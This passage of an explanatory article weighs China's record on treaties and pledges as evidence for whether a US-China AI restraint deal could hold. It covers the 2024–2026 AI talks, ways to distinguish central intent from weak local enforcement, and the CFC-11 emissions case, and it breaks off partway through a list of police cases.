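# China's record of keeping international commitments as evidence about AI restraint

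## The argument from China's record and the AI talks it bears on

China's record of keeping international commitments is the history of how the People's Republic has acted on its treaties, public pledges and understandings with other governments. People now use that history as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and some researchers and company heads want the two governments to agree on AI restraint, meaning a commitment to limit, slow or forgo some development or use of advanced AI. No detailed agreement of that kind exists yet, so people infer how China would behave under one from how it acted on earlier promises.

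### Two readings of one record

On the first reading, China has broken so many promises that an AI pledge would be worthless. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, made this argument in general terms at the Nixon presidential library in July 2020, saying that Beijing treats international agreements "as suggestions". He said that while Ronald Reagan had dealt with the Soviet Union on the basis of "trust but verify", with the Chinese Communist Party "we must distrust and verify". Marco Rubio said at his Senate confirmation hearing for secretary of state in January 2025 that the party had enjoyed the benefits of the global order while ignoring its "obligations and responsibilities".

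Neither man was talking about AI, but their argument is easy to extend to it, and the stakes there are higher. A country that keeps a trade deal while its partner cheats loses some money, but one that holds back its AI developers while the other side races ahead could permanently lose a strategic lead. Even people who want an AI slowdown share this worry. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay but also warned in it that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

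On the second reading, China mostly keeps its agreements, so a pledge could hold. Chinese leaders describe their country this way. Xi Jinping told the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in April 2019 that "honoring a promise carries the weight of gold", and he announced a binding mechanism for carrying out international agreements. Some Western scholars make a milder claim about particular fields. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO*, a 2018 Cato Institute study by James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu, reviewed the complaints that other members had brought against China at the World Trade Organization and found that China had generally responded with some step towards opening its market. But Xi was describing his own government, and the study covers only practices that another country chose to litigate. This evidence is weak support for a claim about AI, but at least as strong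 as Pompeo's.

Some grievances in this debate do not involve a promise. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Distillation may be unfair and may violate a company's terms of use, but it belongs in a record of broken commitments only if it violated a specific commitment.

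A third group thinks both readings start in the wrong place. The fullest case comes from Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Beijing, too, has every reason to defect if it believes that American labs are advancing in secret. She argues that the two governments can cooperate without shared values as long as both want to avoid catastrophe. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing the safeguards, specified development steps would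 slow or pause. She considers perfect checking impossible and thinks the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side is better off keeping the deal.

If Wagman is right, China's record still matters, but less for judging whether China is honest than for showing how earlier breaches became known, how long that took and what consequences they had.

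Others have applied the same idea to smaller steps. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents does not require strategic trust first, only an admission of "shared vulnerabilities". Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said talks would benefit Washington even if it is suspicious, because they would give it insight into Beijing's advances and weak points. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, by contrast, expects the substance to come "only after mutual trust is built".

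### Kinds of promise, and who checks them

Much of the disagreement comes from lumping together different kinds of promises. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a party that breaks it commits a legal wrong. A political pledge is a government's announcement, made alone or with others, of what it will do. It has no legal force, and breaking it mainly harms the government's reputation. A bilateral understanding is an arrangement between two governments, which may take the form of a signed memorandum or just separate press summaries of the same conversation. With press summaries, the two sides may disagree about what they promised. An obligation is disputed when the parties differ over what a promise required, and an outsider has to settle what it meant before calling anything a breach. Compliance means conduct that matches the promise, whatever the reason,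 so a state complies even if it would have acted the same way without the promise.

Any judgement of whether a state has kept a promise also depends on where the evidence comes from. Self-reporting is a state's own account of its conduct, given to a treaty body or to other states, and many treaties use it as their main source of evidence. Independent measurement is evidence gathered without relying on the reporting state, such as air samples taken in a neighbouring country.

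Trade pledges are fairly easy to check because the other party also keeps records. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that China was meeting its requirement to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also said that deliveries of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, were falling short. These are one government's claims about another, but the promises contain numbers, and American exporters and customs offices can count the shipments.

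Commitments to restrain AI can usefully be ordered by depth, meaning how far they make a state depart from what it would have done without the agreement. An incident hotline is shallow because a government can run one and still build whatever it likes, though it may help lead to limits. Rules about use, such as requiring humans to approve certain military actions, go further. Duties on developers go further still. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a comment on what the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri notes that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments turn to what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Wagman's triggered pause is deeper again. The deepest is a cap on training, the computing-heavy process that produces a model, because it would stop each country from building systems that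 it could otherwise have built.

A good record of keeping shallow promises is weak evidence that a government will keep deep ones. Governments also tend to begin with shallow ones. Chen told Ng (2026) that farm trade was fairly straightforward to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with "something relatively easy" (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

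### Official talks from 2024 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. The first commitment came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two countries agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons.

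A government would break that promise by handing the decision to software, but an outsider would have great difficulty detecting the breach because the evidence would be inside nuclear command systems, which states guard very closely. The promise required little change from Washington, since a Biden administration memorandum had prohibited the use of AI to get around launch procedures a month earlier. China had previously resisted making a public declaration, so its visible concession was to make one. Whether it had to change any plans is unknown.

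The next step came when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Accounts differ on what the two sides agreed. The South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article in July, described an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it at the time. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary ten days after the summit, credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. On any of these accounts, the governments promised at most to talk and set no date, so the promise would be hard to break.

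Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and announced that the dialogue had been set up. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. Xi was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and at its close each government published its own text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the governments agree to establish a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications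 between their militaries, though the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Under the September texts, a government could fail to hold the next exchange on time or fail to set up the channel. How the channel should be used is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that no public document specified who would staff it, which incidents required a report, or what either side should do after an alert. Until the governments define a reportable incident, neither can clearly break a duty to report one. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the talks by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel could not remain a verbal arrangement. It called for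 rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and how to deal with a side that did not. Earlier direct lines between the two capitals give some reason for doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to Washington, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Only the American side has described an agreement on military AI. Bessent said in an interview the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation"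 should start without a human being involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions.

The gap between "any" decision and a "major" operation covers most of what armed forces do from day to day. If an American official accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing could reply that its own published account records no such promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now, the understanding is closer to an obligation the two sides could later dispute than to a rule that anyone could check.

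It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. According to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session, and on 24 November Caixin was still describing the dialogue as set for that month. If no session took place in November, both governments missed the only dated commitment in their AI talks, and the lapse would be as much evidence about Washington as about Beijing. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

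### The cases people cite

The AI talks are too recent and too vague to have produced a record of kept or broken promises, so the argument relies on older ones in other fields.

- CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas whose emissions scientists found rising in 2018 despite a worldwide production ban. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and people cite the case both as proof of cheating and, because emissions later fell, as proof that exposure works.
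- HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product, and it matters because China reported destroying nearly all of its output while air measurements pointed to much larger emissions.
- China's climate targets come up because judging them depends heavily on Chinese energy statistics, which the government has revised sharply in the past.
- China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 came with an unusually long list of specific promises, and both camps claim the results.
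- The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the American doubts about China's declarations show what happens when a serious accusation meets a treaty with no routine means of checking it.
- United Nations sanctions on North Korea test whether China enforces rules that it voted for when enforcement hurts a neighbour it wants to keep stable.
- Chemical weapons, arms exports and nuclear testing enter the argument because they concern military secrets, as some AI commitments would.
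- The 2015 understanding with the United States against hacking for commercial gain is perhaps the nearest precedent in form, a bilateral promise about digital conduct with no inspections behind it.

In each case, the lapse alone does not show whether the leadership in Beijing wanted it, failed to prevent it or was itself deceived.

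## How to tell central intent, weak local enforcement and deliberate evasion apart

An apparent breach has four common explanations. The first is central intent, where the national leadership ordered, approved or knowingly tolerated the breach. The second is weak local enforcement, where the leadership wanted compliance but lacked the information, staff or local cooperation to secure it. The third is deliberate evasion, where a firm, an official or a state agency knowingly hid the breach from those checking compliance. The fourth is that the obligation is disputed, in which case there may have been no breach.

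These explanations can overlap, because evasion means concealing a breach, with or without central intent. A factory manager who hides emissions from inspectors is evading, and so is a ministry that files a false declaration on the leadership's orders, but only the false declaration shows what Beijing wanted. Leaders can also intend a breach without evasion, by breaking a promise openly. If they first learn of a local breach a year after it began and then let it continue, what started as weak local enforcement has become central intent.

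### Two starting assumptions

Scholars disagree about which explanation to expect before looking at the facts. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) set out what became known as the managerial view. It argued that governments generally tend to keep their treaties because constantly reweighing the pros and cons takes effort, negotiators have already fitted the text to each side's interests, and officials feel bound by rules they have accepted. On this view, when a state falls short, the usual cause is unclear treaty language, limited capacity or the time that large economic changes take, and only rarely a decision to flout the law. Other parties should therefore mostly respond by clarifying the terms and offering practical help.

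The older realist view is that states keep promises as long as doing so serves their interests. On this view, a breach is a choice, and the way to prevent it is to make the consequences worse for the state. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, wrote that the managerial school treats formal enforcement provisions as "almost irrelevant". He had earlier replied to that school, with David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, that a good compliance record may only show that the treaties required little.

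Each side can point to cases. Zhao (2005), in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*, found that China had met its early targets under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, and attributed much of this to international funding and better administration, which fits the managerial view. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe fits that view poorly because the text was clear, the parties had enough time, and states with more political capacity did not comply better.

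Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove either view in general. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume good faith because doing so is useful for designing better treaties. Someone deciding whether to rely on another state's promise can't settle the matter by assumption, and has to look at how particular breaches came about.

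### Five questions for each case

1. What exactly did the state promise, and how binding was the promise?
2. How did anyone observe the conduct, and how good is the evidence?
3. Who committed the breach, and who gained from it?
4. What did the centre know, and when?
5. What did the centre do once others had exposed the breach?

The inquiry starts with the wording of the promise, which can settle the question. An obligation with a number and a date is harder to dispute than a vague one. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences, for example, required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the country. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Soviets put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, whose compliance was debatable, and then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from it. They regard Krasnoyarsk as the only clear violation among the many that Washington alleged every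 year. The United States also tested limits, by putting opaque shelters over missile silos after promising not to hide them from Soviet satellites.

It also matters who can break the promise. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so a government that has agreed to stop can comply just by controlling its own actions. But to comply with a treaty on sulphur dioxide, a government has to change how thousands of power plants and drivers behave. Local failure is therefore a plausible explanation for excess sulphur dioxide but a very poor one for a nuclear test. It would also be a very poor explanation for a breach of the 2024 pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

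Not every hostile act is a breach, and a treaty does not automatically take effect inside China once Beijing has ratified it. Hua notes in *China and Global Environmental Governance* that China has no systematic law on how to implement an approved treaty. In civil procedure, treaties override domestic law, but in trade China relies on specific domestic laws to put its commitments into effect. If the national government never issued the necessary rules, it is responsible for the failure, whatever local officials did later.

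The main distinction in the evidence is between self-reporting and independent measurement. A large gap between the two suggests that someone hid something, but only if both measure the same thing. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from monitors inside power plant chimneys with satellite data after a stricter standard took effect in July 2014. The chimney monitors showed sulphur dioxide falling by 13.9%, and the satellites showed a decline about half as large. Satellites pick up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the two figures could differ even if every plant reported honestly.

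Independent measurement is also better at showing that a breach happened than at showing who wanted it. An air sample, for example, can't show whether Beijing ordered the emissions. It is also a mistake to treat a lack of evidence as compliance in a field where nobody is measuring.

The identity of the violator is evidence of motive. If many small firms broke the rules to save money and hid it from inspectors, the natural explanation is weak local enforcement combined with evasion. If the violator was a military unit or an agency that answers directly to the national leadership, central intent becomes much more likely. Even in a one-party state, violations can happen without orders from the top, so a benefit to the state doesn't prove that the state gave an order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West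 Germany, even though, as Chayes and Chayes point out, those governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports. But private ownership doesn't clear a government, since officials can protect a firm whose violations they find useful.

What Beijing knew about a breach is usually the most important question and the hardest to answer. The useful evidence is records with dates, such as inspection reports, court cases, complaints from citizens and warnings from other governments. A breach that stopped soon after the first specific warning looks like weak local enforcement, while one that continued for years looks like toleration. It is a mistake to assert that Beijing "must have known", or to treat the absence of a leaked order as proof that it did not. Knowledge inside one ministry is also weaker evidence than knowledge among the leaders who could have overruled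 the interests involved.

The最后 type of evidence is how the government responds when a breach is exposed. Investigations, prosecutions and lasting rule changes suggest that the centre wanted compliance, while obstruction and punishment of the people who reported the breach suggest central intent. *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that Chinese delegates admitted to an "extremely weak" monitoring system after outsiders found illegal production of CFC-11. That admission fits an enforcement gap, but a government that had tolerated the breach might say the same thing, and any government has reason to clean up after being caught. An initial denial is also weak evidence, because officials often deny an accusation before they know the facts. The response is therefore a better guide to what the government will do next time than to what it intended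 before.

### Why local enforcement is often weak in China

Ministries in Beijing write most Chinese regulations, while provincial, city and county governments enforce them. Those local governments also want the factories they regulate to do well. *Effect of government's environmental attention on corporate philanthropy*, a study of heavily polluting Chinese companies, notes that local governments control land, mineral resources, credit and many permits, and that they have often enforced national environmental policy incompletely because they had other goals. The most important is economic growth, which helps local leaders win promotion.

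Since 2005, superiors have judged city leaders partly on whether they meet national environmental targets. This gives the leaders a reason to cut pollution, but also a reason to falsify the figures, especially if their own staff run the monitors.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured how inaccurate local pollution reports had been. As part of a "war on pollution", the central government introduced automatic air monitors to counter suspected tampering by local officials. Cities switched on different days, and the economists compared readings just before and after each switch, in 654 analyses. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so the earlier figures had almost certainly been too low. If the automated readings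 were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had not known how bad their air was.

The result is strong evidence that Beijing was receiving bad information from its own local governments, although it does not show how much of the error came from falsification and how much from poor measurement. A false figure in a Chinese report to a treaty body could therefore have started in a city office, without anyone in the capital knowing it was wrong.

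Automation did not end the tampering, because city environmental bureaus at first ran the new stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the environment ministry handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%.

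After a city signed one of these contracts, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. The city also penalised fewer of the factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, compared with those further away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion wiped out 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities where it happened. The increase in contracts came only from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. The economists have no records of any deal and infer collusion from these patterns, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits them all.

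### Campaigns and central inspection teams

When ordinary enforcement fails, Beijing often turns to campaign-style enforcement, a short and intense drive against one kind of violation. The Communist Party has sent "work teams" into the provinces since 1949. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) describes the environmental inspections that covered all 31 mainland provinces between December 2015 and late 2017. A team drawn mostly from the environment ministry and the party's central office spent about a month in each province. It made surprise visits to firms, opened telephone hotlines, passed complaints to city officials and supervised their work. Each city then had 30 days to send the central government a plan for fixing the problems the team had found.

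People's Daily, the party's newspaper, reported that inspectors had looked into more than 135,000 complaints, punished over 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Karplus and Wu tested whether the inspections reduced pollution, using readings from the public monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25–27% while the inspectors were present. It returned to its earlier level within two or three months after they left, although later estimates by the same researchers put the rebound at only a little over half of the drop. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied cities rather than individual plants in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* and found that some of the improvement lasted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and PM10. Both studies suggest that a campaign can cut pollution quickly, but they differ on how much of the cut lasts.

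A campaign is therefore ambiguous evidence about the central leadership. It shows that the leadership wanted a result then and could get one. If the violations later return, the leadership either could not keep up the pressure or did not care enough to.

### Whether "local failure" is an excuse

The main objection to blaming local officials is that the centre decides how many inspectors to hire, what to measure and which officials to promote. If it leaves an industry unwatched, it can benefit from a breach and truthfully say it did not know.

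Some of the Chinese evidence supports the objection. Karplus and Wu ask why pollution rebounded when central officials could see the automated readings. They found that it rebounded fastest at state-owned plants that answer to the national government and outrank the city officials who are supposed to regulate them. Beijing could have disciplined those plants without a city's help. Beijing also never barred the six monitoring firms from taking contracts in the cities they monitored.

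However, a government that preferred not to know about pollution would be unlikely to install monitors that made its own figures 35% worse, as Beijing did. Beijing hired private firms partly because it had too few professional staff to run the stations, and it tried to keep the firms independent by assigning each one cities in several provinces. Fisman and colleagues suggest that a ban on other local contracts might have deterred bidders. Beijing seems to have wanted accurate information about air pollution, but not enough to close every loophole or confront every powerful polluter.

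*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives a better idea of what local governments could have done all along. The researchers worked with a Chinese non-profit that rates cities on whether they publish the environmental information that national rules require. They randomly chose 25 cities to receive public ratings and secretly rated 25 similar ones. The publicly rated cities released more information and, in the following years, carried out about 90% more inspections than the others. Their high-polluting firms had 37% fewer days with violations.

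These cities could therefore have inspected much more than they did, and some publicity was enough to make them do it. The researchers had picked cities that seemed likely to respond, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They also found that air pollution fell by 8–10%, but this figure comes from the national monitoring stations, whose readings some cities had learned to influence. The inspection result still counts against explaining poor enforcement purely by a lack of staff. It also reflects badly on the central government, because publishing a rating costs little and the disclosure rules were its own.

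Several kinds of evidence would help to separate real inability from chosen ignorance in other fields:

- The cost of the missing check matters. Inability is plausible if the instruments or trained staff did not exist, and much less so if the government already used the same check in a similar industry.
- The blind spots may form a pattern. A government short of capacity should have weak monitoring in many fields, while one that prefers not to know should have it mainly where violations are useful to the state.
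- Specific warnings are important, especially if officials received them before the breach became public and had time to act.
- Leaders who want information tend to protect the people who bring it. If inspectors or journalists lost their jobs for reporting violations, ignorance was probably a choice.
- A government that lacks capacity has good reason to accept foreign equipment, training and data. Refusing them points the other way, although a state may also refuse because it fears espionage.

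In intermediate cases, leaders had general reasons for suspicion but no specific warning. These are most fairly described as enforcement gaps for which the central government shares the blame. If leaders had a specific warning and an affordable way to check, but did nothing, it is reasonable to call that knowing toleration, which is a form of central intent. The distinction affects what a treaty partner should do. Money and training can help a government that is unable to monitor its own firms, but they will do little if the government doesn't want to know. In that case, its partners need measurements that don't depend on it.

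## CFC-11: illegal production found in 2018 and what China did next

The CFC-11 breach came to light through instruments in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan, years after China had announced the end of its production.

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) in spray cans, refrigeration equipment and insulating foam. In foam it acts as a blowing agent, which fills the plastic with small bubbles. When the gas eventually reaches the stratosphere, its chlorine destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

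### What China had promised

China's commitment under the Montreal Protocol leaves little room for dispute, because the treaty requires countries to end the production and use of listed chemicals by fixed dates. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987, and every country has since ratified it. Industrialised countries had to phase out CFCs, the family that includes CFC-11, by the mid-1990s. Developing countries, including China, had until 2010.

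The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay into, also helps factories in developing countries switch to other chemicals. Yang notes that China has received the largest share. By 2005 the fund had approved $623 million for China, according to a decision of the treaty's members published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme. In the same decision, the members noted that China had itself reported exceeding its 2004 limit for a minor group of CFCs. The much larger lapse with CFC-11 did not come to light through self-reporting.

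China announced that it had stopped making CFCs in July 2007, two and a half years early, according to the journalist Feng Hao's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. Since then, it has controlled the remaining ozone-depleting chemicals mainly through quotas. The environment ministry caps production of each chemical and divides the total among licensed firms, while local agencies carry out inspections. Yang counts around 50 licensed producers, which inspectors visit often. The foam industry, which buys the chemicals, is made up of many small and medium-sized firms, and regulators watched it much less closely.

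The treaty limits production and use, but not emissions. Foam made before the ban can legally leak CFC-11 for decades, so a rise in emissions isn't a breach in itself. To establish a breach, someone had to show that factories were making new CFC-11.

### How air samples exposed a hidden source

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions without visiting a factory, because the amount of CFC-11 in the air follows a simple balance:

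yearly change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11. Around 2012 the air held very roughly 5,700 gigagrams (Gg) of it (1 Gg is 1,000 tonnes), so natural processes were destroying about 100 Gg a year. Emissions were a little over half that, so the total was falling.

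With production over, the only large source left should have been the "bank", meaning the CFC-11 still inside old foam and equipment. The bank shrinks as it leaks, so the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 should have sped up. Instead, Montzka and colleagues found that the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year in 2015–2017. They calculated that average emissions had risen from 54 Gg a year in 2002–2012 to 67 Gg a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, while governments were reporting almost no production.

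A change in air currents could also have slowed the decline, so the researchers looked for other signs of new emissions. Most industrial gases enter the air in the northern hemisphere and take time to mix into the southern one. The difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres had grown by 50%, and other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as lasting. Computer models of the atmosphere could not reproduce the wider gap without extra emissions. In the models, air currents did appear to explain some of the slowdown. If so, the true increase could be as little as half of the 13 Gg.

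Samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave a clue to the location. In autumn, some of the air that reaches the observatory comes from eastern Asia. The levels of other industrial gases from that region had risen and fallen together in the samples every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012. The extra CFC-11 in the air from eastern Asia was therefore new.

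Hawaii is too far away for measurements there to show which country the emissions came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma on a Japanese island. Whenever a plume of pollution passes one of these stations, the CFC-11 reading jumps above its background level. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air in each plume had come from, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best explain the readings.

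They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. (The margin is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies within it.) Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) reports that the region's average annual emissions about doubled, from 6.4 to 13.4 Gg.

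Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. The treaty's scientific panel later gave a wider range, 60 ± 40%, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The size of China's share is uncertain, but the evidence that its emissions rose is strong. That evidence is also hard to dismiss as a foreign accusation, since the panel's advisers included Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University.

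### The foam makers and what they gained

In the weeks after the first study appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in Britain and the United States, tried to identify the firms using CFC-11, which air samples can't do. Its investigators talked to foam companies and traders undercover and bought chemical samples online for testing. In July 2018, EIA reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to blow foam, and that executives had described this as common practice in the industry. According to EIA's later briefing *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the 18 made up more than 85% of the companies surveyed.

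Firms used CFC-11 mainly because it was cheaper. McLaughlin (2018) quotes a company representative who told the investigators that HCFC-141b, the usual legal alternative, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more. According to EIA, as Yang summarises it, new fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 coincided with the start of China's phase-out of HCFC-141b, which the treaty also restricts. Prices rose, and some firms quietly went back to CFC-11. If EIA is right, China's compliance with the treaty on HCFC-141b made it more profitable to violate the earlier ban on CFC-11.

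EIA's evidence has some weaknesses. The companies were not a random sample, and sellers may tell a potential customer what they think the customer wants to hear. EIA's estimate that China was emitting 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year agrees well with the figure from Montzka and colleagues, but EIA made it after that figure was public. Two later findings are better support. Laboratory tests described in EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from firms EIA had investigated, and in 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced the emissions to an area where much of the foam industry operates.

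One of the better arguments that China's central government did not intend the violation is that the known beneficiaries were private firms and their gain was small. At a saving of $150 a tonne, 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would have saved foam makers about $1 million a year, and ten times as much CFC-11 would have saved only about $10 million. The real benefit may have been larger, because HCFC-141b was sometimes in short supply. But a government that had received hundreds of millions of dollars through the treaty would have had little reason to risk that money and its reputation for such a sum.

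### What Beijing knew before 2018

Chinese authorities knew that some people were still making CFC-11. According to official figures in China Daily, they uncovered 14 cases involving the gas between 2010 and mid-2018 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it. But no one could have inferred from 84 tonnes in more than eight years that the country was emitting thousands of extra tonnes a year. Montzka had presented the slower decline at scientific conferences in 2016, but he described it as a puzzle that changes in the atmosphere might explain. The first warnings to name particular firms seem to have come in June and July 2018, when EIA sent the Chinese government details of 19 companies.

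Regulators were also badly equipped to detect the CFC-11. Firms mixed it into a liquid blend for making foam, so inspectors could find it only by testing the blend. Yang writes that inspectors had neither the instruments nor the procedures to do so, because nobody expected a chemical that China had phased out years earlier to come back.

The failure to monitor the raw material is harder to excuse. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, a by-product of other chemical processes. According to China's own account of its response, circulated by UNEP as *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), only 16 companies in the country generate it this way. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept inspectors at these companies in two-week shifts and required the companies to install meters that continuously record how much they produce. Supervising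 16 large plants is much easier than testing the products of a whole industry, and the ministry could have done it from the start of the ban.

The central government therefore had general reasons for suspicion and an affordable check that it didn't use, but no known warning about the scale of the problem. It shares the blame for this enforcement gap. No published evidence shows that national leaders ordered or knowingly tolerated the production.

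### From denial to crackdown

China's first public response was hostile. At a meeting of the treaty's members in July 2018, its delegation praised the scientific study but condemned EIA for "baseless accusations" and said it had collected evidence illegally. The delegation said nine of the 19 companies showed no sign of CFC-11 and that the government was still investigating the others or waiting for test results. At the same meeting, Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at its current level if production was continuing in developing countries.

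In early August, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the Guardian that officials had found one foam maker using CFC-11 and two sites producing it. Feng Hao reported that environment ministry officials were still denying any "regulatory vacuum". By November, four months after the denunciation, Chinese delegates were admitting to the weak monitoring described earlier. The government also invited EIA to China in 2018 and 2019 to discuss enforcement.

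The ministry ran a nationwide campaign from August to October 2018. By China's account, it inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. The average fine, about 233,000 yuan, equals what a firm would save by using about 230 tonnes of CFC-11 at the price difference quoted to EIA. A fine of that size would not deter a large user who thought inspectors were unlikely to return. In summer 2019, inspectors visited another 656 companies in 11 provinces and sent samples from 37 of them for further tests.

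The police cases involved three production sites:

- In Dandong, Liaoning province, officials found two sets of equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride behind a seafood-processing workshop in July 2018. They found no production records.
- The same month in Mengzhou, Henan province, they found one set of equipment, 32.6 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in an idle factory.
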